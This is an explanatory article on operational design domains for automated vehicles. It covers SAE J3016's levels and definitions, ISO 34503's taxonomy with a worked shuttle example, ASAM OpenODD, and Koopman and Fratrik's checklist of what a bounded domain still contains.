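# Operational design domains: bounding driving tasks that cannot be fully specified

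## Why driving is bounded by conditions, and how SAE J3016 defines them

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated driving feature to work. It may cover the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed, the time of day and the streets of one city. A traffic-jam feature, for instance, may be designed only for slow traffic on motorways in fair weather, and a person has to drive in other conditions. The term comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by the engineering standards association SAE International, which also defines Levels 0 to 5 of driving automation.

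Developers limit the conditions in which an automated vehicle operates because nobody can fully specify what it must perceive. This problem arises even in a component that looks simple, the detector that finds pedestrians in camera images.

### What counts as a pedestrian

An engineer can specify a brake valve with a written condition that is true or false of every input, so a tester can check any output against it. Such a condition is hard to write for a pedestrian detector. "A person on foot, visible in the image" excludes a wheelchair user, a child on a scooter, a mechanic kneeling beside a wheel and a man who has fallen in the road, and a driver must brake for all of them. The phrase also doesn't tell the software what to compute, because being a person is not a property of pixels.

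A geometric definition is easier to compute. The engineer might define a person as "an upright figure with a head, a trunk and two legs, between 0.8 and 2.1 metres tall, standing on the ground". That includes shop mannequins and statues and, if the car has a single camera that estimates depth poorly, a footballer printed on the side of a bus. It misses toddlers, a woman in a long coat, a man carrying a mattress, and anyone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, where people often stand before stepping into the road.

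A third attempt could start from what the car needs to know and define a pedestrian as "any person outside a vehicle, at least half visible, who could enter the car's path". This excludes the bus advertisement and probably includes the wheelchair user again. But it doesn't settle whether a mobility scooter is a vehicle, or what counts as visible at night through a wet lens, and to whom. Applying "could enter" also requires predicting what a stranger is about to do. Every repair introduces words as hard to define as "pedestrian" was, and I know of no reason to expect the need for repairs to end.

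People can recognise a pedestrian even if they cannot define one, so developers collect images, pay annotators to mark the pedestrians, and train a model to reproduce the marks. These examples only partly replace the missing specification. A complete specification would be a function that gives the right answer for every possible image, while a training set gives that function's value for only some images. Even a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades can take 256^4096 different values, or about 10^9,864. Nearly all of those are noise that no camera will ever record, but the realistic images still far outnumber those any company could label. Many functions agree on the labelled images and disagree elsewhere, and which one training produces depends partly on factors such as the model's architecture, which have little to do with pedestrians.

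Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) point out in *Setting AI in context* that the training data largely fix how a car's finished perception system behaves, and that whoever selects the data also selects, often implicitly, the conditions to which the system is suited. A detector trained on dry summer streets has a domain even if nobody wrote it down. They interviewed 13 people, most of them at parts suppliers and carmakers. The interviewees described a road environment full of "unknown unknowns", and a follow-up group of four agreed that one problem is that nobody can list all the scenarios inside an ODD. The sample is small and many of the interviewees came from one supplier, but their practical experience on this point matches what the pedestrian example suggests.

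Engineers speak here of the open-world problem: a deployed system meets objects, events and combinations of them that its designers did not list.

### A conditional claim about safety

Driving conditions are much easier to specify than the objects a car must recognize. No one can write a complete definition of a pedestrian, but a single line can limit a car to "these streets, in daylight, below 25 mph". Such limits also help the detector by narrowing the range of scenes its training images must represent, and they can lower the performance required of the car.

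Braking distance illustrates the second effect. It is roughly v²/2μg, where v is speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. At 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, a car stops about 9 metres after the brakes engage on dry asphalt (μ about 0.7), but needs about 64 metres on ice (μ about 0.1). The same detector, if it reliably finds people at 30 metres, therefore gives the car ample room to stop on dry asphalt but far too little on ice.

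Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, traces limits to both sides of this. Some come from perception: a camera may work poorly when bright sunlight strikes it at an oblique angle. Others come from the vehicle's motion, as with water or ice on the road. Once developers have made the limits explicit, Hawkins asks them to demonstrate that

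- the vehicle drives safely while the defined conditions hold,
- it detects when they no longer hold, and
- it then reaches a safe state, by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself to a low-risk stop.

The first demonstration alone would not be enough, because it would show only that the car is safe while the conditions hold. Conditions can change during a trip, as when it starts to rain. Hawkins starts from the premise that a road vehicle must be safe under all conditions, so the car must also be shown to detect when the conditions no longer hold and to reach a safe state. Together the three demonstrations would establish that the car is safe under all conditions, although it drives itself only under some of them.

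Developers can also adjust the conditions. Hawkins says that if they cannot show enough safety inside the domain, they may have to restrict it further. They can keep restricting it until the evidence covers what is left, an option a pure specification would not give them. But a condition they forgot to include may never come up in testing, and a condition may be too vague to test, as when Heyn and colleagues' interviewees asked what "good weather conditions" means.

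### The driving task and the six levels

Engineers need names for the parts of driving to say who is responsible for what inside a domain. SAE International uses the term "dynamic driving task" for all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, from steering, braking and accelerating to planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave. One part of the task is object and event detection and response (OEDR), which means detecting, recognising and classifying what is on and around the road, preparing a response, and carrying it out. The pedestrian detector does a small part of OEDR.

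Fallback is the response when the system cannot continue driving because something has broken or the vehicle is leaving its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder, in its current lane, or even at the depot. The six levels are defined by who does each part.

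| Level | Steering and speed | OEDR | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who stays ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
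| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 3 to 5, the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task while engaged are called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking the user to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to end the drive without anyone's help.

Whether a vehicle must meet Hawkins's demand that it notice when its conditions fail also depends on the level. According to SAE International, Level 3 and 4 features monitor and enforce their own limits and will not engage outside them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the feature on. A Level 2 feature therefore has a domain, but its level does not require the car to stay within it.

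An ADS may operate briefly outside its domain while it performs the fallback, because leaving the domain is one of the events that trigger it. If a Level 4 car designed for clear weather drives into a fog bank, it must still find the shoulder. Its designers therefore have to consider some conditions outside the domain, but only for the length of a safe stop.

### How J3016 defines the domain

The first edition of J3016, published in January 2014, used "driving mode" where the standard now uses "operational design domain". The committee has since advised against the older term as imprecise, because it excludes many of the conditions that make up a domain. The latest published edition dates from April 2021. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) differs from it only in number, name and small editorial points, and is listed in the British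 standards catalogue as current but under review. A successor is in preparation. The German standards institute, DIN, gives August 2023 as the start of the project in its *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

The 2021 version of SAE J3016 defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". It names environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics, but the words "including, but not limited to" leave the list open. SAE International explains that it gives less detail about the attributes of domains than about the roles of system and user because so many domains are possible. Others have since tried to fill in the list, for example in ISO 34503, but Hawkins notes that none of the public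 attempts he reviews would claim to guarantee completeness. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees all accepted the SAE definition and all complained that nobody had standardised a format for it. Most also thought it incomplete, for example because it omits the state of the vehicle's own sensors, and ten of the 13 wanted it to name road and lane conditions explicitly.

One example in J3016 is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. This domain is quick to understand, but its description doesn't mention rain, gates, marching soldiers, or stray dogs. It also doesn't mention people in camouflage, who may be absent from the training data of a detector trained in a city. All of these are inside the domain unless someone adds a condition to exclude them.

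A feature has only one ODD, however many conditions define it. SAE International says it is wrong to speak of several, because the ODD is a single set with many dimensions, and the feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion at once. For example, a vehicle that has left the base is outside the ODD even if it is travelling at 20 mph in daylight. A single car can have several features, each with its own level and ODD, such as adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4.

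A driving system's level of automation is separate from its operational design domain, so comparing levels alone is misleading. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers that keep out other traffic and the weather. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer, despite its lower level. The shuttle comes closest to a case where limiting the conditions removes the unpredictability of the open world, because physical barriers enforce the limits. On a public street, the developer can specify the conditions in writing but has no barriers to enforce them.

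Level 5 has an unlimited domain, but this only requires the system to drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive a conventional car within its region of the world. A system still qualifies as Level 5 if it stops to wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, or if its manufacturer restricts it to one country for legal or commercial reasons. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

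Under J3016, the edge of a limited domain is softer than a written list suggests. Weather and lane markings can change within seconds, and SAE International does not treat every such change as an ODD exit. The ADS determines when a change calls for fallback. In J3016's example, a Level 3 motorway feature requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map, other sensors or the car in front. When they fade again for longer, it asks the user to take over. Read literally, the domain excluded both stretches. Tolerating short gaps is sensible engineering, because a car that handed back control at every worn patch of paint would be a nuisance and probably a danger. But it means that the software sets the working boundary, and the written domain alone does not show exactly where it is. Similarly, the people Heyn and colleagues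 interviewed knew of no good practice for determining whether a system is still within its intended context.

The other qualification, in a footnote, is that a manufacturer's choice of domain may reflect business considerations unrelated to technical limits, such as revenue potential and risk management. A company might leave out a district because few people there would pay for rides, or exclude night driving to limit its liability. So a narrow domain is weak evidence that the system would fail outside it. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to drop a feature altogether. *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (S&P Global, April 2026) attributed German carmakers' retreat from Level 3 to cost and weak demand as well as narrow domains.

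### A statement of intent

The definition concerns what a feature is designed to do, not how well it does it. SAE International is explicit about this for the levels. The committee holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on its knowledge of the design, development and testing. This leads to some conclusions that look odd at first. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it encounters a road it cannot handle. The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car remains the fallback-ready user even while asleep, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver at the wheel.

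The manufacturer sets the domain in the same way, so knowing that a car was inside its ODD is not enough to infer its failure rate. Many practitioners seem to read more into the term. Heyn and colleagues report that all 13 interviewees associated the ODD with safety and performance guarantees, and they write that a specific level of safety holds only in a "clearly specified and tested" domain. Hawkins recommends using the written domain to define test environments and to check whether the training and validation data cover the right conditions. Any guarantee comes from the test results, so a company that publishes a domain without them has told the public only which conditions it was aiming for.

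I think a declared domain is very useful even though it is only a statement of intent. Without one, nobody could call a test unrepresentative or a use improper, or ask after a crash whether the car should have been driving itself there.

### What the bounds leave in

An operational design domain restricts the conditions in which a system drives, but not the driving task itself. At Level 3 and above, the system performs all object and event detection and response (OEDR), so within its domain it must detect, classify and respond to whatever it encounters, including things the domain's conditions don't mention. Even a system limited to 25 mph in daylight on a military base must detect pedestrians without a definition of a pedestrian.

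J3016 itself contains cases of this kind under remote assistance, which is advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main additions of 2021. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 4 vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks "within its ODD" and reports that it cannot get past, so the remote assistant sends it a new path. In the other, the vehicle stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The ADS does all the driving in both examples.

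Neither vehicle has left its domain and nothing on board has failed, so neither of the two triggers for fallback has occurred. Each vehicle is unable to handle conditions it was designed for. Its makers could hardly have prevented this by defining the domain differently. Nobody can check for "no unannounced roadworks" before setting out, and "no bags" would be absurd, because cardboard, foil balloons and tumbleweed would need excluding too. In 2019, the safety researchers Koopman and Fratrik made the wider point with a long list of what domain descriptions tend to leave out.

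The two examples are also mild, because in each the vehicle detects that it is stuck, stops, and requests help. Hawkins's first demonstration still holds because the car stays safe, although the trip is disrupted. This depends on the classifier being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If it confidently classified a bundled-up person on the road as an empty bag, nothing would prompt the car to request help.

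When a vehicle does call for help, someone has to be ready to respond, and the industry is still working out how to train these operators. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, issued training guidance for Level 4 and 5 fleets. AVSC (2026) recommends baseline training topics, a qualification process, recurrent and remedial training, and attention to interface design and operators' well-being.

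## ISO 34503: writing a domain down attribute by attribute

J3016 leaves its list of conditions open, so two developers can describe the same streets in ways that can't be compared. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, gives them common headings and is intended mainly for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It arranges driving conditions in a tree, from broad categories down to attributes, which are single conditions such as road type or rainfall rate. It also contains rules for turning attributes into statements about one system.

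Two earlier texts explain much of ISO 34503. In August 2020 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883, a fast-track specification whose content informed the ISO standard. Khastgir (2020), its technical author, gives numerical classes for weather and light in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. The second text is ISO's draft, *Road Vehicles* (2022). ISO members voted on it between July and September 2022, and ISO changed some of its wording before publication.

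### The three branches

ISO's top-level categories are scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements in both the 2020 and 2022 texts. Scenery is anything with a fixed location, including things whose state changes, such as a traffic light, a bridge that opens for boats, or a road whose traffic reverses direction at certain hours. Environmental conditions are the weather, the air, the light and the vehicle's data links. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself. ISO treats all attributes as equally important, so the developer has to work out which ones endanger a particular vehicle.

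The 2023 edition divides scenery into zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, basic road structures and temporary structures. A zone may be a geofenced area (one with a boundary drawn on a map), a school zone, a port, a moving work zone, or a place with interference from tall buildings, overhead wires or dense foliage. Drivable area is the most detailed category. Its types range from motorways to parking spaces and shared space, where vehicles mix with pedestrians and cyclists. The geometry covers curve radius, banking and slope. Lanes have dimensions, type, direction, speed limit and markings, which may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. A developer can therefore state whether the faded lane lines in J3016's motorway example are inside the domain.

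The 2020 British text is equally detailed about the road surface. It separates loose, segmented and uniform surfaces, lists cracks, potholes, ruts and swells as damage, and includes ice, flooding, standing water, mirage, and contamination by leaves, oil or mud. It lists five kinds of roundabout, each with or without signals, and five kinds of intersection. It classes tunnels, toll plazas and rail crossings as special structures, and detours, roadworks and refuse collection as temporary ones. The 2023 edition has clauses on all these groups, under slightly different names.

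For the environment, Khastgir's 2020 text gives units and classes:

| Attribute | How to express it | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Mean speed in m/s, ideally over 2 to 10 minutes, and the peak 3-second gust | 13 Beaufort classes, among them gentle breeze (3.4–5.4), near gale (13.9–17.1) and hurricane force (32.7 or more) |
| Rainfall | mm/h, with the time and area of averaging | Light under 2.5; moderate 2.5–7.6; heavy 7.6–50; violent 50–100; cloudburst over 100 |
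| Snowfall | How far a person can see | Light over 1 km; moderate 0.5–1 km; heavy under 0.5 km |
| Illumination | Lux | Day over 2,000; low ambient light between 1 and 2,000; night under 1 |
| Cloud | Oktas (eighths of the sky) | Clear 0–1; partly cloudy 1–7; overcast 8 |

Most of these bands are suggestions, and a developer may choose others. One okta of cloud falls into two classes. The light-rain limit of 2.5 mm/h reappears as an example in both the 2022 draft and the 2023 edition.

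A rainfall limit depends on the averaging time as well as the intensity. Suppose it rains at 2 mm/h for nine minutes and at 30 mm/h for one. The ten-minute mean is (9 × 2 + 30)/10 = 4.8 mm/h, which is moderate rain, but the worst one-minute mean is 30 mm/h, which is heavy. A vehicle limited to moderate rain is therefore inside its domain by the ten-minute mean but outside it by the one-minute mean. For this reason, the British text requires the time interval and spatial scale to be stated with the intensity, and warns that the rain at the vehicle may far exceed the average.

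Particulates include fog, smoke, dust, sea spray and volcanic ash. Khastgir suggests measuring fog by the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air dims a standard beam of light to 5% of its original strength. He warns that visibility, a measure of human sight, applies directly only to sensors that work at the wavelengths people see. Connectivity matters if the vehicle depends on it to drive safely. Its two categories are satellite positioning and communication with vehicles or infrastructure. Temperature was optional in 2020, had its own clause in the 2022 draft, and is under weather in the 2023 edition.

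In the 2020 text, the short dynamic branch covers traffic and the subject vehicle, meaning the automated vehicle itself. The traffic attributes are density, volume, flow rate and types of agent, including animals, parked cars, and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The subject vehicle's attributes are its speed and any fixed routes. The 2023 edition adds horse riders to the 2022 draft's definition of a vulnerable road user.

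### From attributes to statements

The 2023 edition has a clause on the definition format, which covers inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements, objective boundaries, human readability, and ways to extend the list of attributes and relate them to each other. The 2020 text left the format out of its scope but gave an example, in which sentences begin "we allow" or "we do not allow", followed by values in brackets. One sample domain allows motorways with at least two lanes of at least 3.7 metres, excludes minor roads, and ends with an exception that forbids motorways in rainfall. Khastgir points out that a checklist is easier to fill in but may not capture a dependency like this one between road type and weather.

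ISO's example of a conditional boundary, in both the draft and the published edition, is a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. A boundary can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, so that two readers reach the same verdict. Such measurements are hard to write correctly. One of the 2020 examples allows curved roads with a radius of curvature below "1/500 m". Taken literally, that limit is two millimetres, which excludes every real bend. The intended limit is presumably a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, meaning a radius of 500 metres or more. An engineer would correct the error without noticing, but a program would apply the limit as written.

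Omissions cause more misunderstanding. Under the 2023 edition, a developer who names an attribute also includes everything beneath it in the tree, so "rainfall" without a qualifier includes a cloudburst. A system that copes only with light rain needs the 2.5 mm/h limit in its definition. The 2022 draft required that level of detail ("shall"), but the published edition only recommends it ("should"). Similarly, if a developer names a zone, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless a statement excludes it.

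ISO 34503 lets a developer leave out irrelevant attributes, subject to the definition format. ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, is an industry body that writes data formats for vehicle testing. A concept paper for ASAM's own format distinguishes permissive from restrictive handling of attributes that no statement mentions. The system accepts every value of such an attribute under a permissive reading and none under a restrictive one.

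Khastgir reproduces a definition from the Capri project, which tested driverless pods off-road at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. It allows shared space, wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and any illumination, but does not mention fog. The pods could therefore run in thick fog under a permissive reading but not under a restrictive one. The limits also do not line up with the named classes, since 10 mm/h is already heavy rain. The two versions of the Capri definition also disagree, because the checklist accepts snow and standing water in "small depths only" while the written sentences accept both without giving a depth.

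A restrictive reading is the safer default, since a forgotten attribute then shrinks the domain instead of enlarging it. But it works only on attributes in the taxonomy, and ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive. ISO lets developers add attributes if they put each one in the right place in the tree, justify it and avoid conflicts with the existing ones. Adding attributes is worthwhile because, as Hawkins warns, an omitted condition may not be considered in the safety work.

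### A shuttle in ten statements

Suppose a manufacturer offers a small English town a driverless Level 4 shuttle that would run on a loop between the railway station and the hospital. The town and the numbers are invented, but the form follows the 2020 British examples. The table lists ten statements and checks them in three places.

| Statement | Market Street, June, noon | Hospital Road, November, 3 pm | Mill Lane, April, 10 am |
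|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zone: we allow the geofenced loop | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| 2. Road type: we allow minor roads and shared space, not distributor roads | Shared space | Minor road | Minor road |
| 3. Surface: we allow asphalt and paving, dry or wet, not ice, snow or flooding | Dry paving | Wet asphalt | Dry asphalt |
| 4. Junctions: we allow T-junctions and crossroads, not roundabouts | None | T-junction | None |
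| 5. Temporary structures: we do not allow detours | None | None | None |
| 6. Wind: we allow gusts up to 15 m/s | 4 m/s | 11 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 7. Rain: we allow up to 7.6 mm/h, as a one-minute mean | 0 | 6 mm/h | 0 |
| 8. Light: we allow more than 2,000 lux | 80,000 | 2,600 | 20,000 |
| 9. Traffic: we allow vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and animals | Market crowd | Cars, cyclists | Cars, a dog |
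| 10. Speed: we allow up to 20 km/h, but only 12 km/h when rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h | 8 km/h | 18 km/h | 15 km/h |

Every statement holds on Market Street, so the shuttle is inside its domain. A charity collector in the crowd wearing an inflatable dinosaur costume would count as a pedestrian under statement 9, but the statement does not help the detector recognise him.

Hospital Road satisfies every statement except the last. At 18 km/h in 6 mm/h of rain, the shuttle is outside its domain, but it can return by slowing to 12 km/h. Speed is unusual among the attributes because the vehicle controls it. If the rain exceeds 7.6 mm/h, the shuttle exits its ODD at any speed. ISO recommends that the system detect such a boundary early enough to stop in a minimal risk condition, continue in a degraded mode, or hand over to a user if one is standing by, though a Level 4 shuttle must manage without the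 handover.

Mill Lane has a level crossing, and none of the ten statements mentions rail crossings. The crossing is outside the domain under a restrictive reading and inside it under a permissive one. Under ISO's rule for zones, it belongs to the ODD because it lies within the geofence and no statement excludes it. By including it in the geofence, the manufacturer has claimed that its shuttle can handle barriers, warning lights and trains. To exclude it, the manufacturer needs to add an eleventh statement, "we do not allow rail crossings", and change the shuttle's route.

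### What the town wants and what the shuttle meets

The target operational domain (TOD) is ISO's term for the conditions in which a system will be expected to operate. Here the TOD comes from the town council, which wants a service from 6 am to 11 pm every day of the year, with a stop at the hospital's main entrance, beyond a roundabout on a distributor road.

The shuttle's domain leaves out large parts of the loop's service. In December the town has about eight hours of daylight, so statement 8 rules out more than half of the 17-hour service. Statement 3 excludes frosty mornings, and statements 2 and 4 exclude the hospital entrance. But the shuttle's domain includes crossroads, which the loop doesn't have, so neither domain contains the other.

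The 2023 edition is not very clear on how the target operational domain (TOD) and the ODD should relate. In one place it describes the TOD as often a superset of the ODD. Elsewhere it expects the ODD of any system operating in the TOD to be the superset, then allows for either. These passages are consistent if buyers should demand an ODD that covers the whole TOD but usually get one that doesn't. ISO adds that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in a TOD, and calls for risk mitigation measures wherever the TOD is larger than the ODD.

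The shuttle's manufacturer could extend the domain to darkness and test it again, or the council could accept a summer daytime timetable and run an ordinary bus with a driver at other times. ISO expects that a city council may write its own ODD definition for a procurement, so the council and the manufacturer could compare their lists line by line before signing.

ISO changed the definition of the TOD between the 2022 draft and the standard published in August 2023. The draft defined it as the real-world conditions that a system may experience during deployment, and BSI (2023) used nearly the same words in its April vocabulary. The published standard made it a set of conditions in which the system "will be expected to operate". The later wording describes the council's tender better, because a tender records expected conditions, and the actual weather may exceed them.

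A third term, the current operational domain (COD), refers to the conditions around the vehicle at one moment. On Hospital Road at 3 pm, it includes a minor road, rain at 6 mm/h, light at 2,600 lux and gusts of 11 m/s. The check during driving compares the COD with the ODD. The table shows the same comparison done by hand.

### Testing and monitoring, which the scope leaves out

The standard's scope excludes basic test procedures and monitoring requirements for the attributes. Test procedures were once planned, and ASAM's *ISO/AWI 34503*, a summary of the early work item, still lists them among the contents.

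The body of the 2023 edition requires developers to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes they have used. It recommends tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, for example to check that the system does not engage where it should not. It also distinguishes an ODD from a scenario, which adds behaviour. The shuttle's ODD includes the presence of cyclists, while a scenario might have a cyclist swerve round a parked van in front of it. Test engineers have to invent the swerve because the ODD statement does not include it.

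The published edition has weaker wording on monitoring than the 2022 draft. The draft used "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO standards, for the ADS perceiving its operating environment and being aware of near-real-time attribute values. The published edition uses "will", which reads as a description. ISO kept "shall" for the ability of the system or its dispatcher to compare the defined ODD with the COD, but set no accuracy, delay or sensor for the comparison. The shuttle's manufacturer can comply with a rain limit of 7.6 mm/h on paper and still have to decide whether the vehicle carries a rain gauge, reads the wiper setting or calls the weather service.

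### From PAS 1883 to a format for machines

BSI (2025) describes how it recast PAS 1883 as guidance for using ISO 34503, removing what ISO had superseded, elaborating the grammar of the statements and adding examples. According to its catalogue entry, BSI withdrew the 2020 edition, *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, on 25 March 2025. The free replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), has extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. According to the consultation draft, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide would also include detailed examples of how wind and rain vary in space and time, which would help with the shuttle's seventh statement. Test procedures and monitoring requirements remained outside its scope.

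Written sentences are still hard for software to check, so ASAM set out to create a common format. Its concept paper describes a gap between the taxonomies and simulation, where a program has to decide thousands of times whether a test scenario lies inside a domain. According to the paper, test engineers wanted to know whether a definition is well formed and free of contradictions, data scientists wanted to see which scenarios a change to the ODD adds or removes, and road operators wanted to warn vehicles whose planned route will probably take them outside their limits.

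Khastgir proposed the project, which began in August 2022. ASAM had scheduled a public review for January 2024, but comments did not close until February 2025. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 and lists it as the current version, free to download. OpenODD consists of a data model and ways of writing it out in YAML (a plain-text format readable by people and programs), in spreadsheets, and in ASAM's own language for test scenarios. Users can translate a definition from one format into another and describe the operational domain, the TOD and the COD as well as the ODD.

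If the shuttle's domain is written in such a format, a program can test statement 10 against a year of weather records and count the hours at reduced speed. It can also find the two-millimetre bend. It cannot write the missing statement about rail crossings, although a restrictive setting would exclude the crossing from the domain unless the zone rule included it.

### Whether the taxonomy describes the road or the system

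Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that the ISO and BSI taxonomies are misnamed because they classify the operational domain (OD), meaning the surroundings in which vehicles travel, rather than the ODD. Shakeri reasons that an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever engineers alter its sensors or design, while a list of road types and weather is the same for every vehicle.

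His mathematics makes the distinction concrete. Each attribute A₁, …, Aₙ has a set of possible values D₁, …, Dₙ, and the operational domain is the set of all combinations:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An OD described by two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and the presence of pedestrians (true or false), has 3 × 2 = 6 elements. An ODD specification joins statements about attributes with "and" and "not", and the ODD is the set of OD elements for which the specification is true. The specification "motorway and no pedestrians" is true for one of the six elements. The vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when the specification is true of its COD, so monitoring consists of checking this condition.

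Shakeri's example also has a speed limit, which contains a boundary error. The wording allows the system to drive "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60, so only the wording permits exactly 60. He treats attributes that a specification does not mention as permitted, which he calls the permissive assumption. He leaves conditional and time-dependent statements to later work, although his "and" and "not" can already express a simple condition like the shuttle's tenth statement. A limit such as two minutes of heavy rain needs more than these operators, because his test applies to a single moment.

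The objection is right about the concept, and ISO's position is close to it. The 2023 edition defines an operational domain separately, and its scope refers to a taxonomy of operating conditions that enable the definition of an ODD. ISO also replaced "Taxonomy for operational design domain" in the draft's title with "Specification for operational design domain", but the clause that contains the tree is still headed "ODD taxonomy". Shakeri warns that loose terms cause delays and safety risks, but he offers thin evidence for this. His main example is that, as far as he knew, researchers could generate test scenarios from ODDs but not from the attributes of an operational domain.

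His distinction is most useful when something goes wrong. When a cloudburst puts a shuttle outside its ODD, its operator still needs terms to describe the conditions. A taxonomy of the road provides those terms, and so does the council's tender, which describes the town before any manufacturer has bid.

Shakeri also separates the ODD, a set of conditions, from an ODD specification, a text that defines the set. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues collected requirements for ODDs from standards and industry reports and matched them to methods in the research literature. They concluded that one ODD description cannot support all engineering uses, because their requirements differ so much. This conclusion is compatible with J3016's rule of one ODD per feature, because several descriptions can define the same set of conditions.

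Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, find ISO 34503 too detailed for comparing products. They cut it down to country, road users, road types, environmental conditions, speed band and an open field, with the SAE level in front. The shuttle becomes `4 | GB | ★ | U | LR | v2 | fixed loop`: Level 4, Britain, any road users, urban roads, daylight only but wet roads allowed, under 25 km/h. A journalist can compare two shuttles this way, but the line omits wind, junctions, and the difference between drizzle and a cloudburst, so a safety engineer cannot use it.

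Hillen and colleagues also found a lack of methods for managing changes to an ODD, and saw potential in systematic, knowledge-based ways of defining one. Adding an evening service for the shuttle would mean deleting only the statement about light from its ODD, but the manufacturer would then have to find every training image, test result and monitoring threshold that relied on daylight.

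## Koopman and Fratrik's list: what a bounded domain still contains

A taxonomy helps a developer describe driving conditions, but a vehicle inside its domain also has to deal with what is on the road, its own manoeuvres and its own breakdowns. In 2019, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Frank Fratrik of the company Edge Case Research published a checklist for all of these in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* They started from 2017 guidance from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, which described a domain by road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". They had learned from a variety of vehicle projects that the "other" part could be very long.

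### Four axes

Their list has four axes: the ODD, object and event detection and response (OEDR), manoeuvres, and fault management.

| Axis | Some of the entries |
|---|---|
| ODD | Slope and camber; glare; social norms and customary signals between drivers; blue stop signs; temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation |
| OEDR | Bouncing drink cans, steel bridge joints and falling leaves that look like obstacles; downed power lines; funeral processions; attempted carjackings; vehicles that fail to move when others expect them to |
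| Manoeuvres | Turns, lane changes and parking; fuelling, repair and the car wash; a change of owner |
| Fault management | Smashed insects on a sensor; a half-filled tanker; an out-of-date map; bias in the training data |

The first axis overlaps with the ISO attributes, although social norms would be hard to place under scenery, environment or dynamic elements. The second axis mostly covers things a driver encounters rather than conditions. Koopman and Fratrik suggest that a "temporary" obstacle is, for practical purposes, one that isn't on the map, so some vehicle has to be the first to encounter it.

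Koopman and Fratrik treat the axes as dimensions of a single space. One point in it might be a wet town street, a child stepping out between parked cars, a right turn, and mud on the side camera. The developer must either exclude each such combination from the intended operating space or ensure that the vehicle handles it. Calling a combination unlikely is not enough without a rigorous justification. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur on average once in a thousand years for someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, but five times a year for a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each cover 50,000 miles a year.

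Even when its makers declare a combination out of scope, the vehicle still has to detect that it has left the space for which they validated it, a task that the list includes under fault management. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) cites this part of the list and proposes that the vehicle carry a model of its remaining capabilities. The vehicle could then adapt its driving, perhaps by avoiding right turns while the side camera is dirty, as well as switch to a fallback.

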